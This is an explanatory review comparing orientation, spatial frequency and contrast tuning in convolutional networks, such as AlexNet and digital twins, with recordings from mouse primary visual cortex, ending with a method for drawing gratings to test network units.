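# Orientation and Contrast Tuning in Convolutional Vision Networks Compared with Mouse Visual Cortex

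## Neurons, network units and tuning curves

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive visual input, respond strongly to some patterns of light and hardly at all to others. Neuroscientists often test these neurons with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. They record how a neuron's response changes as they rotate the stripes, make them finer or coarser, or raise the contrast. An artificial vision network can take the same gratings as input, and researchers can treat each number it computes on the way to its output as a neuron's response and compare the two systems. Many of the networks in this work are convolutional, a design explained below, and large public recordings of mouse V1 neurons are available for comparison.

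### Receptive fields, simple cells and complex cells

The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can influence the neuron's firing. This definition comes from Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), but the term is older. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* traces it to Sherrington, who used it for the area of body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex. Hartline extended it to light falling on the retina, and Kuffler then found that retinal receptive fields are concentric, with "on" and "off" zones.

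David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first tested neurons in the cat's visual cortex with Kuffler's stimuli, circular light and dark spots, but the neurons did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, the breakthrough came by accident in 1958, when a cell they had been recording from for hours suddenly fired rapidly as they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope. They then turned to lines and edges, and published a first account in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959).

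Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper covers 303 cortical cells in forty anaesthetised cats. They classed 233 of them as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, separated by straight, parallel boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between regions of opposite type, and a map of the regions roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. Because the boundaries are straight, the field has an orientation. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees away from that orientation usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. Diffuse light over the whole field produced almost no response.

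The other 70 cells were complex. Maps made with small spots did not predict their responses. One cell fired to a narrow horizontal slit placed almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across, but tilting the slit a few degrees or widening it markedly reduced the response. Complex cells therefore prefer the same orientation across a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions.

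The division between simple and complex cells is not entirely clean. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of their simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and acknowledged that further study might have shown some to have complex properties. Later recordings, which *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reviews briefly, suggest that cells in V1 vary widely in how complex they are.

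Simple and complex cells differ in how they respond to a grating's phase, the position of its stripes within the image. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes simple cells as selective for phase and complex cells as responding strongly across a wide range of phases. A standard model, used in *Object recognition in primates*, builds a complex cell by adding up simple cells that differ only in phase. Suppose a simple cell's response to a grating of phase φ is max(0, cos φ), so that the cell is silent for half of the cycle. Adding three more cells with preferred phases of 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives a total response of |cos φ| + |sin φ|. This total stays between 1 and about 1.41, so the complex cell responds at every phase.

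### What a tuning curve records

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus. To measure one for orientation, an experimenter holds the grating's other properties fixed, shows each orientation several times and averages the responses. *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (Inman, 2006) gives the example of a cat looking at stripes. Vertical stripes strongly activate one set of neurons, horizontal stripes strongly activate another, and diagonal stripes activate both at an intermediate level. The orientation curve is typically bell-shaped. The same procedure gives a curve for spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) or contrast (the brightness difference between light and dark stripes relative to the mean).

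A neuron's tuning curve depends on the conditions under which it is measured. According to *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability*, the curve can scale up or down, gain a constant offset, shift its peak or change its width. Contributing factors include stimulus contrast and the animal's movement and brain state. In a trained network with fixed weights, a unit normally gives the same response to the same image every time, but its tuning curve still depends on the stimulus properties the experimenter held fixed. *IRIS* (2026), for instance, tests vision transformers, a different family of networks, with gratings at 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies, but always at full contrast.

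A tuning curve alone also doesn't show which stimulus a neuron encodes best. The neuron responds most strongly at the peak of the curve, but a small change of stimulus alters the response most on the steep flanks, so the flanks are better for telling similar stimuli apart. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, showed that the best-encoded stimulus can move from the flank to the peak as the noise in the neuron's responses grows.

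### How a convolutional network works

AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, is a convenient example because neuroscientists have studied it extensively. Its input is an image 227 pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel.

1. A filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, lies over one patch of the image. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, plus a constant: z = b + Σ w·x. The sum is large when the patch looks like the filter. AlexNet's first filters measure 11 × 11 pixels by three colours.
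2. The same filter moves across the image, in AlexNet four pixels at a time, and produces one sum at each stop. The resulting 55 × 55 grid of numbers is a channel. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels.
3. Rectification sets every negative sum to zero and leaves positive sums as they are: max(0, z). Engineers call this function a ReLU, for rectified linear unit.
4. Pooling condenses each channel. AlexNet takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, at every second position, so a pooled value changes less when the pattern shifts slightly.
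5. The next layer applies its own filters to the channels of the layer before. Its units draw on a larger part of the image and can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected ones in which every unit takes input from the whole preceding layer. The last of these yields a score for each of 1,000 categories.

A filter followed by rectification works much like the textbook simple cell. Pooling across positions resembles the summing across phases in the complex-cell model, since shifting a grating sideways is the same as changing its phase.

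Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. AlexNet has about 60.9 million of them. For each labelled image, the training program measures the error between the network's scores and the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over a very large number of images. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) point out in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* that nothing in this procedure requires the network's units to match neurobiology.

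### What counts as one unit

A unit is one output value of a network layer, treated as if it were a neuron. The first convolutional layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, each applied at 55 × 55 positions, which gives 290,400 units. Units from the same filter differ only in position. Pospisil and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million units in the whole network. They tested only the unit at the spatial centre of each channel, plus all the units of the fully connected layers, which left 22,096. This number still counts a filter's output before and after rectification as two units.

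For gratings that fill the image, using only the central unit of each filter loses little information. Shifted copies of the filter receive the same stripes at different phases, so after averaging over phase, they have nearly the same tuning except near the image border. Counting them all would inflate the sample without adding information. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each of the 108 numbers at the end of a network's visual stage as a unit.

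### Three kinds of network

A task-trained network learns a visual task, such as naming objects, without any neural data. AlexNet, for example, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. If the units of such a network have tuning like that of V1 neurons, the similarity must come from the images, the task, the architecture or the training procedure. Comparing the two is a way to find out which of these is enough.

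A digital twin is a network trained to predict the recorded responses of real neurons. Lima and colleagues trained theirs on video and V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. A visual encoder processes each frame, a recurrent stage carries information from one frame to the next, and a separate readout for each mouse predicts its neurons' responses. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) describes the same general design, with an encoder followed by a readout for each recorded population. One of these populations consisted of 7,863 V1 neurons from a single mouse.

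It matters where in a digital twin tuning is measured. Each output represents one recorded neuron and is trained to match it, so testing the outputs with gratings shows whether the fit carries over from natural video to artificial stimuli. The encoder's hidden units do not correspond to individual recorded neurons, and training shapes them only indirectly. Lima and colleagues found that twins with similar prediction scores can differ in the tuning of their hidden units. They also state that digital twins are not circuit-level mechanistic models of cortex.

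An untrained network, which has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights, serves as a control. A random filter will respond somewhat more to one orientation than to another by chance, so weak selectivity is not evidence of learning. When Pospisil and colleagues fitted a model of curvature tuning to an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the upper range of correlations in the trained network. Any tuning an untrained network shares with neurons comes from its architecture, the stimuli or the method of analysis.

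### Where the comparison started

The first layer of a trained image classifier is easy to inspect because its filters can be displayed as small pictures. Many of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Each is limited to a narrow range of orientations and spatial frequencies, much like V1 receptive fields. The network developed these filters during training without being explicitly programmed to.

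Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images, not just AlexNet, all tend to form Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in their first layer. This happens so reliably that engineers suspect a software bug when the filters are absent. The filters also appear in networks that learn without labels, so a network does not need to learn to name objects to form them.

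Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, trained networks on either true labels or random labels, which leave no meaningful category to learn. They measured how strongly the first-layer filters together respond to each spatial frequency. This frequency profile was nearly the same for true and random labels, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 on three image collections, and neither profile resembled that of the random starting weights. In a simplified linear network, they derived the profile from the statistics of the image patches, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

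They also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the rest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, deep networks performed about as well this way as with a trained first layer. This result may not hold generally, because Yosinski and colleagues found that random lower layers did less well on the much larger ImageNet than earlier work on small datasets had suggested. The profile also pools all the filters and stays the same under certain mixings of them, so it does not show whether any single filter is oriented. The random-label result therefore applies only to spatial frequency, and orientation tuning needs to be tested separately.

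### Four meanings of "resembles"

The claim that network units resemble neurons can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Similar example curves.* Some unit has a tuning curve like that of some neuron. This is the easiest claim to support, since a large network offers thousands of candidates. Pospisil and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's second layer that fitted a model of curvature tuning about as well as a good neuron from V4, a mid-level visual area of the monkey (correlations of 0.78 and 0.76). When they moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes bore almost no relation to those at the centre. V4 neurons typically keep their preferences under such shifts.

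2. *Similar distributions over a population.* The units as a group show the same spread of preferences and selectivity as the neurons as a group. In the same study, only the deepest four layers had a median tolerance to shifts that came near the V4 median or exceeded it. Some researchers compare population geometry instead, meaning how far apart the population's responses to different stimuli lie. That is a separate measurement: *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) shows that different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry.

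3. *Similar mechanism.* The unit and the neuron arrive at their tuning by the same kind of computation. Tuning curves alone rarely settle this, even within the brain. Hubel and Wiesel noted that light on an inhibitory region might silence a simple cell by removing excitation or by direct inhibition, and that their evidence did not distinguish the two.

4. *Similar role in behaviour.* The tuning does the same job for the network's task as it does for the animal. To test this, one has to alter the units or the neurons and see what happens to performance. The frozen first layers of Chowers and Weiss are an experiment of this kind on the network side, and there the usual first-layer filters turned out to be dispensable.

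## How mouse visual cortex responds to gratings

Published measurements of orientation and contrast tuning in mouse neurons depend heavily on how experimenters made them. Some experimenters record from anaesthetised mice and others from awake ones. Some use electrodes to count spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal to each other. Others use two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope measures light from a fluorescent dye or protein inside the neurons. The light brightens when a neuron fires and calcium flows in.

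### The main recordings

Vision researchers long neglected the mouse. In *Highly selective receptive fields in mouse visual cortex*, Niell and Stryker (2008) suggested that its poor acuity and lack of orientation maps may have been the reason. They inserted silicon electrode arrays into V1 of anaesthetised mice. They identified each neuron's cortical layer from the pattern of electrical currents along the array, and used the shape of its spikes to judge whether it was probably excitatory or inhibitory. Receptive-field properties varied with cortical layer and cell type. The probable inhibitory neurons were generally less selective, so the mix of cell types in a sample affects its average selectivity.

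Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, imaged 7,018 cells in the upper layers of V1 in 30 awake, head-fixed mice. The cells carried GCaMP6f, a protein that fluoresces in the presence of calcium. The mice saw high-contrast sine-wave gratings of random orientation and spatial frequency, four per second for 20 minutes. The researchers used linear regression to estimate how strongly each combination of orientation and spatial frequency drove each cell, averaged over phase. The resulting two-dimensional map for each cell showed joint tuning to orientation and spatial frequency, much as in cats and monkeys. The average map had a prominent response at low spatial frequencies.

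The largest surveys come from the Allen Institute. Its open imaging dataset covers nearly 60,000 neurons from six visual areas and four cortical layers in 243 awake mice, all shown a systematic set of stimuli. Most classes of neuron in this dataset respond to only some of the stimuli, so a neuron that does not respond to gratings may still respond to other visual stimuli. The institute's electrode survey of cortex and thalamus, *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy* (2021), found that how closely firing follows the passing stripes of a drifting grating correlates with an area's position in the visual hierarchy. Recordings that pool several visual areas are therefore a poor substitute for recordings from V1.

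### How many neurons respond

An early electrode study reported that 87% of mouse V1 neurons responded to gratings, but two-photon studies have consistently found that about half do. Part of the gap arises because electrodes cannot detect a neuron that stays silent, as O'Herron, Levy and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity*. Leaving silent neurons out of the total raises the share that respond.

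Neurons' responses to gratings also depend on their depth in the cortex. O'Herron and colleagues showed seven anaesthetised mice full-contrast gratings drifting in 16 directions and imaged 6,720 neurons using OGB-1, a synthetic dye that enters all the cells around the injection site. About 50% of neurons responded in the upper part of layer 2/3, compared with more than 80% deeper in that layer and around 90% in layer 4, which receives much of the input from the thalamus. The response to the preferred direction nearly doubled from upper layer 2/3 to layer 4.

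The unresponsive neurons near the surface were not simply damaged, since 95% of the neurons tested there responded when the experimenters puffed glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, onto them. The choice of stimulus doesn't explain the trend either, because the experimenters had set the position and spatial frequency of the gratings to suit cells at the border of layers 1 and 2, and this should have favoured the shallow neurons.

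The share of neurons that respond also depends on how many different gratings the mouse sees. In *Adult-Onset Auditory Deprivation Enhances Attenuation of Neural Responses in the Visual Cortex*, Pham, Mesik and colleagues (2026) studied how deafness affects vision in awake mice, using only horizontal gratings in a small part of the visual field. About 40% of layer 2/3 neurons respond to drifting gratings, and about 20% of those prefer horizontal ones. The team therefore expected roughly 8% to respond, and their count was close to that.

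### Orientation selectivity

The global orientation selectivity index (gOSI), a common measure of selectivity, is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every orientation and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. O'Herron and colleagues found an average gOSI of 0.36 in upper layer 2/3 and 0.32 in layer 4. If a neuron's response varies sinusoidally with orientation, a gOSI of 0.36 means that it responds about six times as strongly to its preferred orientation as to the perpendicular one.

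Average orientation selectivity was nearly constant across depth because two trends offset each other. Neurons with strong responses were more selective and more common in the deeper layers, but among neurons of similar response strength, selectivity fell with depth. A sample that includes only strongly responding neurons will therefore look more selective than the cortex as a whole. The standard deviations reported with the averages (0.05 and 0.02) measure variation between imaged regions rather than between individual neurons, so they cannot be used as the width of a population distribution.

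Many papers use a simpler index, the difference between the responses to the preferred and orthogonal orientations divided by their sum. For the sinusoidal neuron above, this index would be 0.72. Both indices are called "OSI" in the literature, so a value is hard to use without its formula.

More mouse V1 neurons prefer horizontal or vertical stripes than oblique ones, and this bias is stronger in young mice than in older mice.

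### Spatial frequency, and its effect on preferred orientation

Mouse V1 neurons prefer coarse stripes. In *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016) imaged upper layer 2/3 in five lightly anaesthetised mice, using the calcium indicator OGB-1. They analysed the cells that responded reliably, about 85 of about 156 per mouse. The gratings drifted in 12 directions, at four or five spatial frequencies between 0.01 and 0.16 cycles per degree. Their counts for one group of 83 tuned cells imply that 57 preferred a frequency from 0.02 to 0.04 cycles per degree, 16 a coarser grating and 10 a finer one. At 0.04 cycles per degree, one light and one dark stripe together span 25 degrees of the visual field.

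Pham and colleagues cite a somewhat higher range, with mouse V1 neurons most sensitive at 0.05 to 0.2 cycles per degree. Their own static gratings ran from 0.1 to 1.1 cycles per degree, and the coarsest produced the largest response. An experiment can only reveal preferences among the frequencies it includes, so the choice of test range probably explains part of the disagreement.

Ayzenshtat and colleagues also compared each cell's orientation curve at its preferred spatial frequency with its curves at the next lower and next higher frequencies. Selectivity was lower at both, and the preferred orientation shifted by an average of 22.9 degrees at the lower frequency and 18.5 degrees at the higher one. These are absolute differences, so noise in the fitted curves must account for some of the shift. Noise is less likely to explain why the average shift ran steadily in one direction from low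 to high frequency.

The usual model of a simple cell, a symmetric Gabor filter, prefers the same orientation at every spatial frequency, so it cannot reproduce the shifts in preferred orientation that mouse cells show when spatial frequency changes. Ayzenshtat and colleagues reproduced the effect by tilting the filter's oval envelope 30 degrees relative to its stripes. The preferred orientation then moves one way for coarser gratings and the other way for finer ones. An orientation curve measured at a single spatial frequency may therefore give a preferred orientation about 20 degrees from the one at the cell's best frequency.

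### Contrast

Camillo, Ahmadlou and Heimel (2020), in *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1*, recorded 59 V1 neurons in four anaesthetised mice with silicon electrodes. Full-screen gratings of 0.05 cycles per degree appeared at contrasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They drifted at temporal frequencies from 0.5 to 16 Hz; at 1 Hz, one full cycle of stripes passes a given point each second. The experimenters fitted each neuron's responses with a Naka–Rushton function, a standard curve that rises with contrast and levels off. The median fit explained 98% of the variance, but such a high figure is easier to reach when a curve with three adjustable parameters is fitted to only five contrasts.

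Such a curve is usually summarized by C50, the semisaturation contrast, which is strictly the contrast at which the fitted response reaches half its saturating amplitude. Camillo and colleagues instead used the contrast at which the response is half its value at full contrast. The two definitions agree for a neuron that saturates early. If a neuron's response rises linearly with contrast, it never saturates, so C50 is undefined under the first definition and 0.5 under the second.

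C50, the contrast that produces half the full-contrast response, was significantly higher for gratings at 8 Hz than at 0.5 Hz. The response averaged over all the neurons rose almost in a straight line with contrast, which puts the population's C50 near 0.5. Individual neurons saturated more than the average did. A straight-line model explained a median of 83% of the variance in their responses across contrast and temporal frequency. A model with divisive normalization, which divides each neuron's input by the pooled activity of many neurons, explained a median of 92%.

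Normalization can account for the higher C50 at 8 Hz. Fast gratings drive the normalization pool weakly, so it divides the response by less, and the response keeps growing at high contrast. The same reasoning predicts a similar effect for very slow gratings, which also drive V1 less than the best frequency does, but Camillo and colleagues did not find one. The median preferred temporal frequency also rose with contrast, from 1.23 Hz at a contrast of 0.1 to 2.90 Hz at 0.9. A network that processes single images has no temporal frequency, so anyone comparing its C50 with a mouse value has to choose a drift rate for the mouse.

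The standard Naka–Rushton function cannot rise and then fall, so it describes two kinds of neuron poorly. Camillo and colleagues occasionally saw "super-saturated" neurons, whose response fell at the highest contrasts. Pham and colleagues mention earlier reports of layer 2/3 neurons that prefer one particular contrast, although most neurons respond more as contrast increases.

Reported C50 values depend partly on which neurons experimenters exclude. Pham and colleagues fitted the function to calcium responses at six contrasts from 0.04 to 0.85, plus a blank screen. They dropped cells with an R² (the share of variance explained) below 0.8, and also cells whose fitted curve had not reached 90% of its maximum by a contrast of 0.85. The second rule limits C50 to below about 0.28 if the exponent that sets the curve's steepness is 2, and to below about 0.49 if it is 4. This mattered little for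 their study, which compared C50 before and after deafening and found no significant change. But the average C50 of such a sample describes only cells that saturate, so it would be too low as an estimate for V1 in general.

### Contrast curves in the thalamus

Signals from the retina reach V1 mainly through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus. Tang, Ardila Jimenez and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Receptive Field Properties of Neurons in the Mouse Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, recorded 185 LGN neurons in anaesthetised mice with electrode arrays. They measured contrast responses in 131 of them, with gratings of 0.03 cycles per degree drifting at 1 Hz, and obtained good fits for 128. The curves had four shapes:

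- 58 neurons ignored changes at low contrast and responded increasingly at higher contrast.
- 50 rose in a nearly straight line and had not saturated at the highest contrast, 0.98.
- 11 responded from very low contrasts and saturated early.
- 9 followed an S-shape, with a slow start, a steep rise and then saturation.

Only 20 of the 128 neurons fell into the two groups with clear saturation. C50, again defined relative to the response at full contrast, averaged about 0.5 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Contrast curves already vary this much in the input to V1, so the shape of a V1 neuron's curve is weak evidence about what the cortex itself computes. Camillo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the link between contrast and temporal frequency in their data may originate in the LGN or the retina.

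Spatial frequency tuning is also present in the LGN, before signals reach the cortex. Of 92 LGN neurons with good fits, 47 responded best to the coarsest gratings, so the experiment could not establish their true preference. The other 45 had a median preference of 0.035 cycles per degree, close to the V1 values above. But Tang and colleagues found orientation selectivity in only a few LGN neurons, which supports the view that it arises mostly in the cortex.

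### Spikes and calcium signals

Calcium fluorescence is an indirect measure of spiking, and a cell's tuning curve measured from fluorescence can differ from the one measured from spikes, partly because fluorescence need not be proportional to the number of spikes. If fluorescence grows as the square of the spike rate, weak responses shrink relative to strong ones, and a sinusoidally tuned neuron with a gOSI of 0.25 in spikes has a gOSI of 0.44 in fluorescence. If the neuron's spike rate rises linearly with contrast, the same squaring raises the contrast that gives half the full response from 0.5 to 0.71. An indicator that saturates at high spike rates lowers both values instead. The preferred orientation does not change in either case, as long as fluorescence always increases with spike rate.

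Light from the surrounding tissue is another source of error. Neighbouring mouse neurons prefer many different orientations, so their stray light adds a roughly constant amount to a neuron's tuning curve, which lowers its gOSI. Experimenters correct for this by subtracting a fraction of the surrounding signal, but they choose the fraction differently. O'Herron and colleagues estimated it from small blood vessels and got values between 0.35 and 0.72, while Pham and colleagues used 0.7 throughout. Subtracting too little leaves some of the error in place, and subtracting too much makes neurons look more selective than they are.

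Calcium imaging is also slow. O'Herron and colleagues took about 0.8 images per second while gratings drifted at 1.5 Hz, too few to tell whether a response followed the individual stripes. The ratio F1/F0 is the size of a response's variation with the stripes' phase divided by the mean response. Measuring it requires electrodes or much faster imaging. Using electrodes, Tang and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 88 of 92 LGN neurons.

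Despite these differences, Ayzenshtat and colleagues cite earlier work in which direction tuning curves measured with OGB-1 were similar to those measured with electrodes. Preferred orientations can probably be compared across the two methods. Selectivity indices and C50 values depend more on the method, so they should be compared only between recordings of the same kind.

### Running, arousal and anaesthesia

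Running markedly changes the activity of a mouse's visual neurons, but the effect is much weaker or absent in marmosets, which are small monkeys. LMU München's *Neurobiologie* (2026) lists several known changes during movement: neurons respond more strongly, their timing changes, and neighbouring neurons influence each other less. In theoretical work described in the article, Jonathan Gant and Wiktor Młynarski attribute the species difference to what the eyes take in. Mouse neurons respond to large, coarse regions of a scene, which change a great deal when the animal runs. Neurons serving the primate fovea, the area of sharpest vision, process fine detail that already changes quickly when the animal is still.

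If running multiplies all of a neuron's responses by the same factor, its preferred orientation, gOSI and C50 stay the same. If running adds a constant, gOSI falls, and a constant equal to the neuron's mean response halves it. Selectivity measured from a mix of running and resting trials can therefore be too low.

Arousal also affects visual responses. Experimenters often track it through pupil size, since the pupil widens as arousal rises. Pham and colleagues found no significant change in pupil size after their gratings appeared. Still, in their control mice, responses to some fine gratings in the peripheral visual field were weaker a week later, a change they link to familiarity with the stimuli.

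Most spatial properties of receptive fields are similar in anaesthetised and awake mice. Temporal properties differ more clearly, with LGN neurons in awake mice preferring faster gratings and giving more sustained responses. In V1, however, Camillo and colleagues cite preferred temporal frequencies of 2.8 and 2.99 Hz for the two states, which do not differ significantly.

### How mouse V1 differs from monkey V1

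Mice can resolve about 0.5 cycles per degree and humans about 60, according to Camillo and colleagues. Macaque monkeys come close to the human figure. A grating of several cycles per degree is therefore easily visible to a monkey but too fine for a mouse to see. A network's spatial frequencies are measured in cycles per pixel, which have no fixed equivalent in degrees, so whether they fall in the mouse's range or the monkey's depends on how many degrees the experimenter assigns to the image.

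In monkeys, V1 neurons with similar orientation preferences are grouped in columns, and the preferences change in an orderly way across the cortical surface. Mouse V1 lacks these ordered columns, although neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, as *Pattern and Component Motion Responses in Mouse Visual Cortical Areas* (2015) notes. Researchers often call the mouse's arrangement of orientation preferences "salt and pepper".

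That description is slightly too strong, because Ringach and colleagues found that nearby neurons have more similar tuning than distant ones, with the similarity decaying over about 38 micrometres. The trend was significant in 42 of 74 experiments when each was analysed separately. They also reanalysed data from an influential rat study that had reported no such relationship, and found one among cells within 100 micrometres of each other. The original analysis had hidden it by including pairs up to 250 micrometres apart. Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022), in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons also cluster into patches that respond mainly to increases in light and patches that respond mainly to decreases, as they do in higher mammals. Orientation preferences still cluster much more weakly in mice than in monkeys.

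The species also differ in how many neurons respond. Two-photon studies of cats and primates typically find that more than 90% of V1 neurons respond to gratings. In those animals the microscope reaches only the upper part of layer 2/3. At the same depth in mice, only half of the neurons respond. O'Herron and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits of V1, and perhaps its role, may differ between rodents and other mammals.

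### Reference values

All values are for V1 unless the table says otherwise. C50 here means the contrast that gives half the response at full contrast.

| Measure | Value | Recording | Gratings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons responding | About 50% in upper layer 2/3, 90% in layer 4 | Anaesthetised, OGB-1 imaging | Drifting, contrast 1, 0.033–0.063 cycles/degree | O’Herron and colleagues |
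| Mean gOSI | 0.36 in upper layer 2/3, 0.32 in layer 4 | Same | Same | O’Herron and colleagues |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Mostly 0.02–0.04 cycles/degree | Lightly anaesthetised, OGB-1 imaging | Drifting, contrast 1, 1.5 Hz | Ayzenshtat and colleagues |
| Shift in preferred orientation away from best spatial frequency | 22.9° (lower), 18.5° (higher) | Same | Same | Ayzenshtat and colleagues |
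| Preferred temporal frequency | Median 2.83 Hz | Anaesthetised, electrodes | Drifting, contrast 0.9, 0.05 cycles/degree | Camillo and colleagues |
| C50 of the population average | Near 0.5, from a nearly linear response | Same | Drifting, contrast 0.1–0.9, 0.5–16 Hz | Camillo and colleagues |
| C50 in the LGN | Mean about 0.5, range 0.10–0.98 | Anaesthetised, electrodes | Drifting, 0.03 cycles/degree, 1 Hz | Tang and colleagues |
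| Preferred spatial frequency in the LGN | Median 0.035 cycles/degree, band-pass cells only | Same | Drifting, contrast 0.98, 1 Hz | Tang and colleagues |

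## Measuring orientation and spatial frequency tuning in a network

To measure tuning in a network, an experimenter chooses units and generates gratings in the network's input format. The experimenter then records each unit's response to each grating, computes tuning curves and indices from the responses, and drops the units that do not respond. The main example in this section is the procedure of Lima and colleagues, who tested their digital twins with a grid of 2,048 gratings. The same steps work for task-trained and untrained networks.

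### Choosing the layer and the units

A unit's layer limits which spatial frequencies it can prefer. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide, so a full cycle of a grating fits inside one only if the grating's spatial frequency is at least about 0.09 cycles per pixel. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer can draw on a region up to 163 pixels wide, enough to fit a full cycle of a much coarser grating.

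An experimenter can measure a convolutional channel's response at one position or average it over the whole map. Pospisil and colleagues used the central position. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, averaged over all positions when they measured spatial frequency tuning in image classifiers. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, also averaged over the map. For gratings that fill the image, the two methods give similar orientation and spatial frequency tuning curves, because only the grating's phase differs between positions.

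Tuning measured at a single position in a feature map can differ from tuning averaged over the whole map because of effects at the image border. Many convolutional layers surround their input with zeros so that filters can be applied up to the border. The step from the grating to the zeros creates a vertical or horizontal edge, and nearby units may respond to it. A whole-map average includes those units, which make up a large share of a small map. AlexNet's last pooled map measures 6 × 6, so 20 of its 36 positions lie on the border. Averaging over the map also averages over phase, so a unit's phase sensitivity has to be measured at a single position.

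The 108 encoder outputs that Lima and colleagues tested have no spatial layout, so the team did not have to choose a position, but they also could not avoid the border. *IRIS* avoids a sharp border by fading the grating out with a Gaussian envelope, but this introduces a range of spatial frequencies. If the envelope's standard deviation is 10 pixels, the frequencies have a standard deviation of about 0.016 cycles per pixel, which is more than the lowest frequency in the 2,048-image grid.

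### Matching the network's input

The gratings must have the same pixel range as the images the network learned from. Lima and colleagues scaled their training videos from 0 to 1 and drew their gratings in the same range. The version of AlexNet that Pospisil and colleagues tested takes values up to 255, so they set their brightest pixels to 255. Jang and Tong trained their networks on greyscale images, which they normalized by subtracting the mean of the ImageNet pixels and dividing by the standard deviation.

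Leaving out this last step effectively makes the grating brighter and greatly lowers its contrast. The usual ImageNet values for the red channel are a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. With these values, an unnormalized full-contrast grating running from 0 to 1 gives the network the same red-channel input as a normalized grating running from 0.485 to 0.714, which has a contrast of about 0.19.

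Resizing is another source of error. If the software draws a grating of 0.1 cycles per pixel on a 256-pixel image and the network's preprocessing shrinks the image to 224 pixels, the frequency becomes 0.114 cycles per pixel.

Comparing responses to the test stimuli with responses to natural images can help detect scaling errors. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the simple shapes used by Pospisil and colleagues produced a range of responses similar to or larger than that for photographs. From the first fully connected layer onwards, the range for shapes was only a third to a half of that for photographs. Weak responses to gratings may therefore indicate a scaling error in a first layer, but not necessarily in a late one.

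### Drawing the gratings

Lima and colleagues computed the brightness of the pixel at (x, y) as

I(x, y) = μ + (c/2) · sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

Here μ is the mean brightness (0.5), c the contrast, f the spatial frequency in cycles per pixel, θ the orientation and φ the phase. At a contrast of 1, brightness runs from 0 to 1. With any other mean, an amplitude of c/2 no longer gives a contrast of c, and a full-contrast grating would run past 0 or 1. Cutting off the excess flattens the peaks or troughs and adds unintended finer stripes.

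The grid combines

- 16 orientations, 11.25 degrees apart;
- 16 phases, 22.5 degrees apart;
- 8 spatial frequencies from 0.01 to 0.32 cycles per pixel, each about 1.64 times the one before.

This makes 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 images, each 60 pixels high and 80 wide, all at full contrast. Contrast curves need a separate set of images.

In this formula, θ is the direction in which brightness changes, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. Other researchers use 0 for horizontal stripes, and confusing the two conventions could turn a bias towards horizontal stripes into a bias towards vertical ones. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, note that there is no standard convention and advise drawing the stimulus in every figure. Image software usually counts y downwards, which also reverses the direction in which angles increase.

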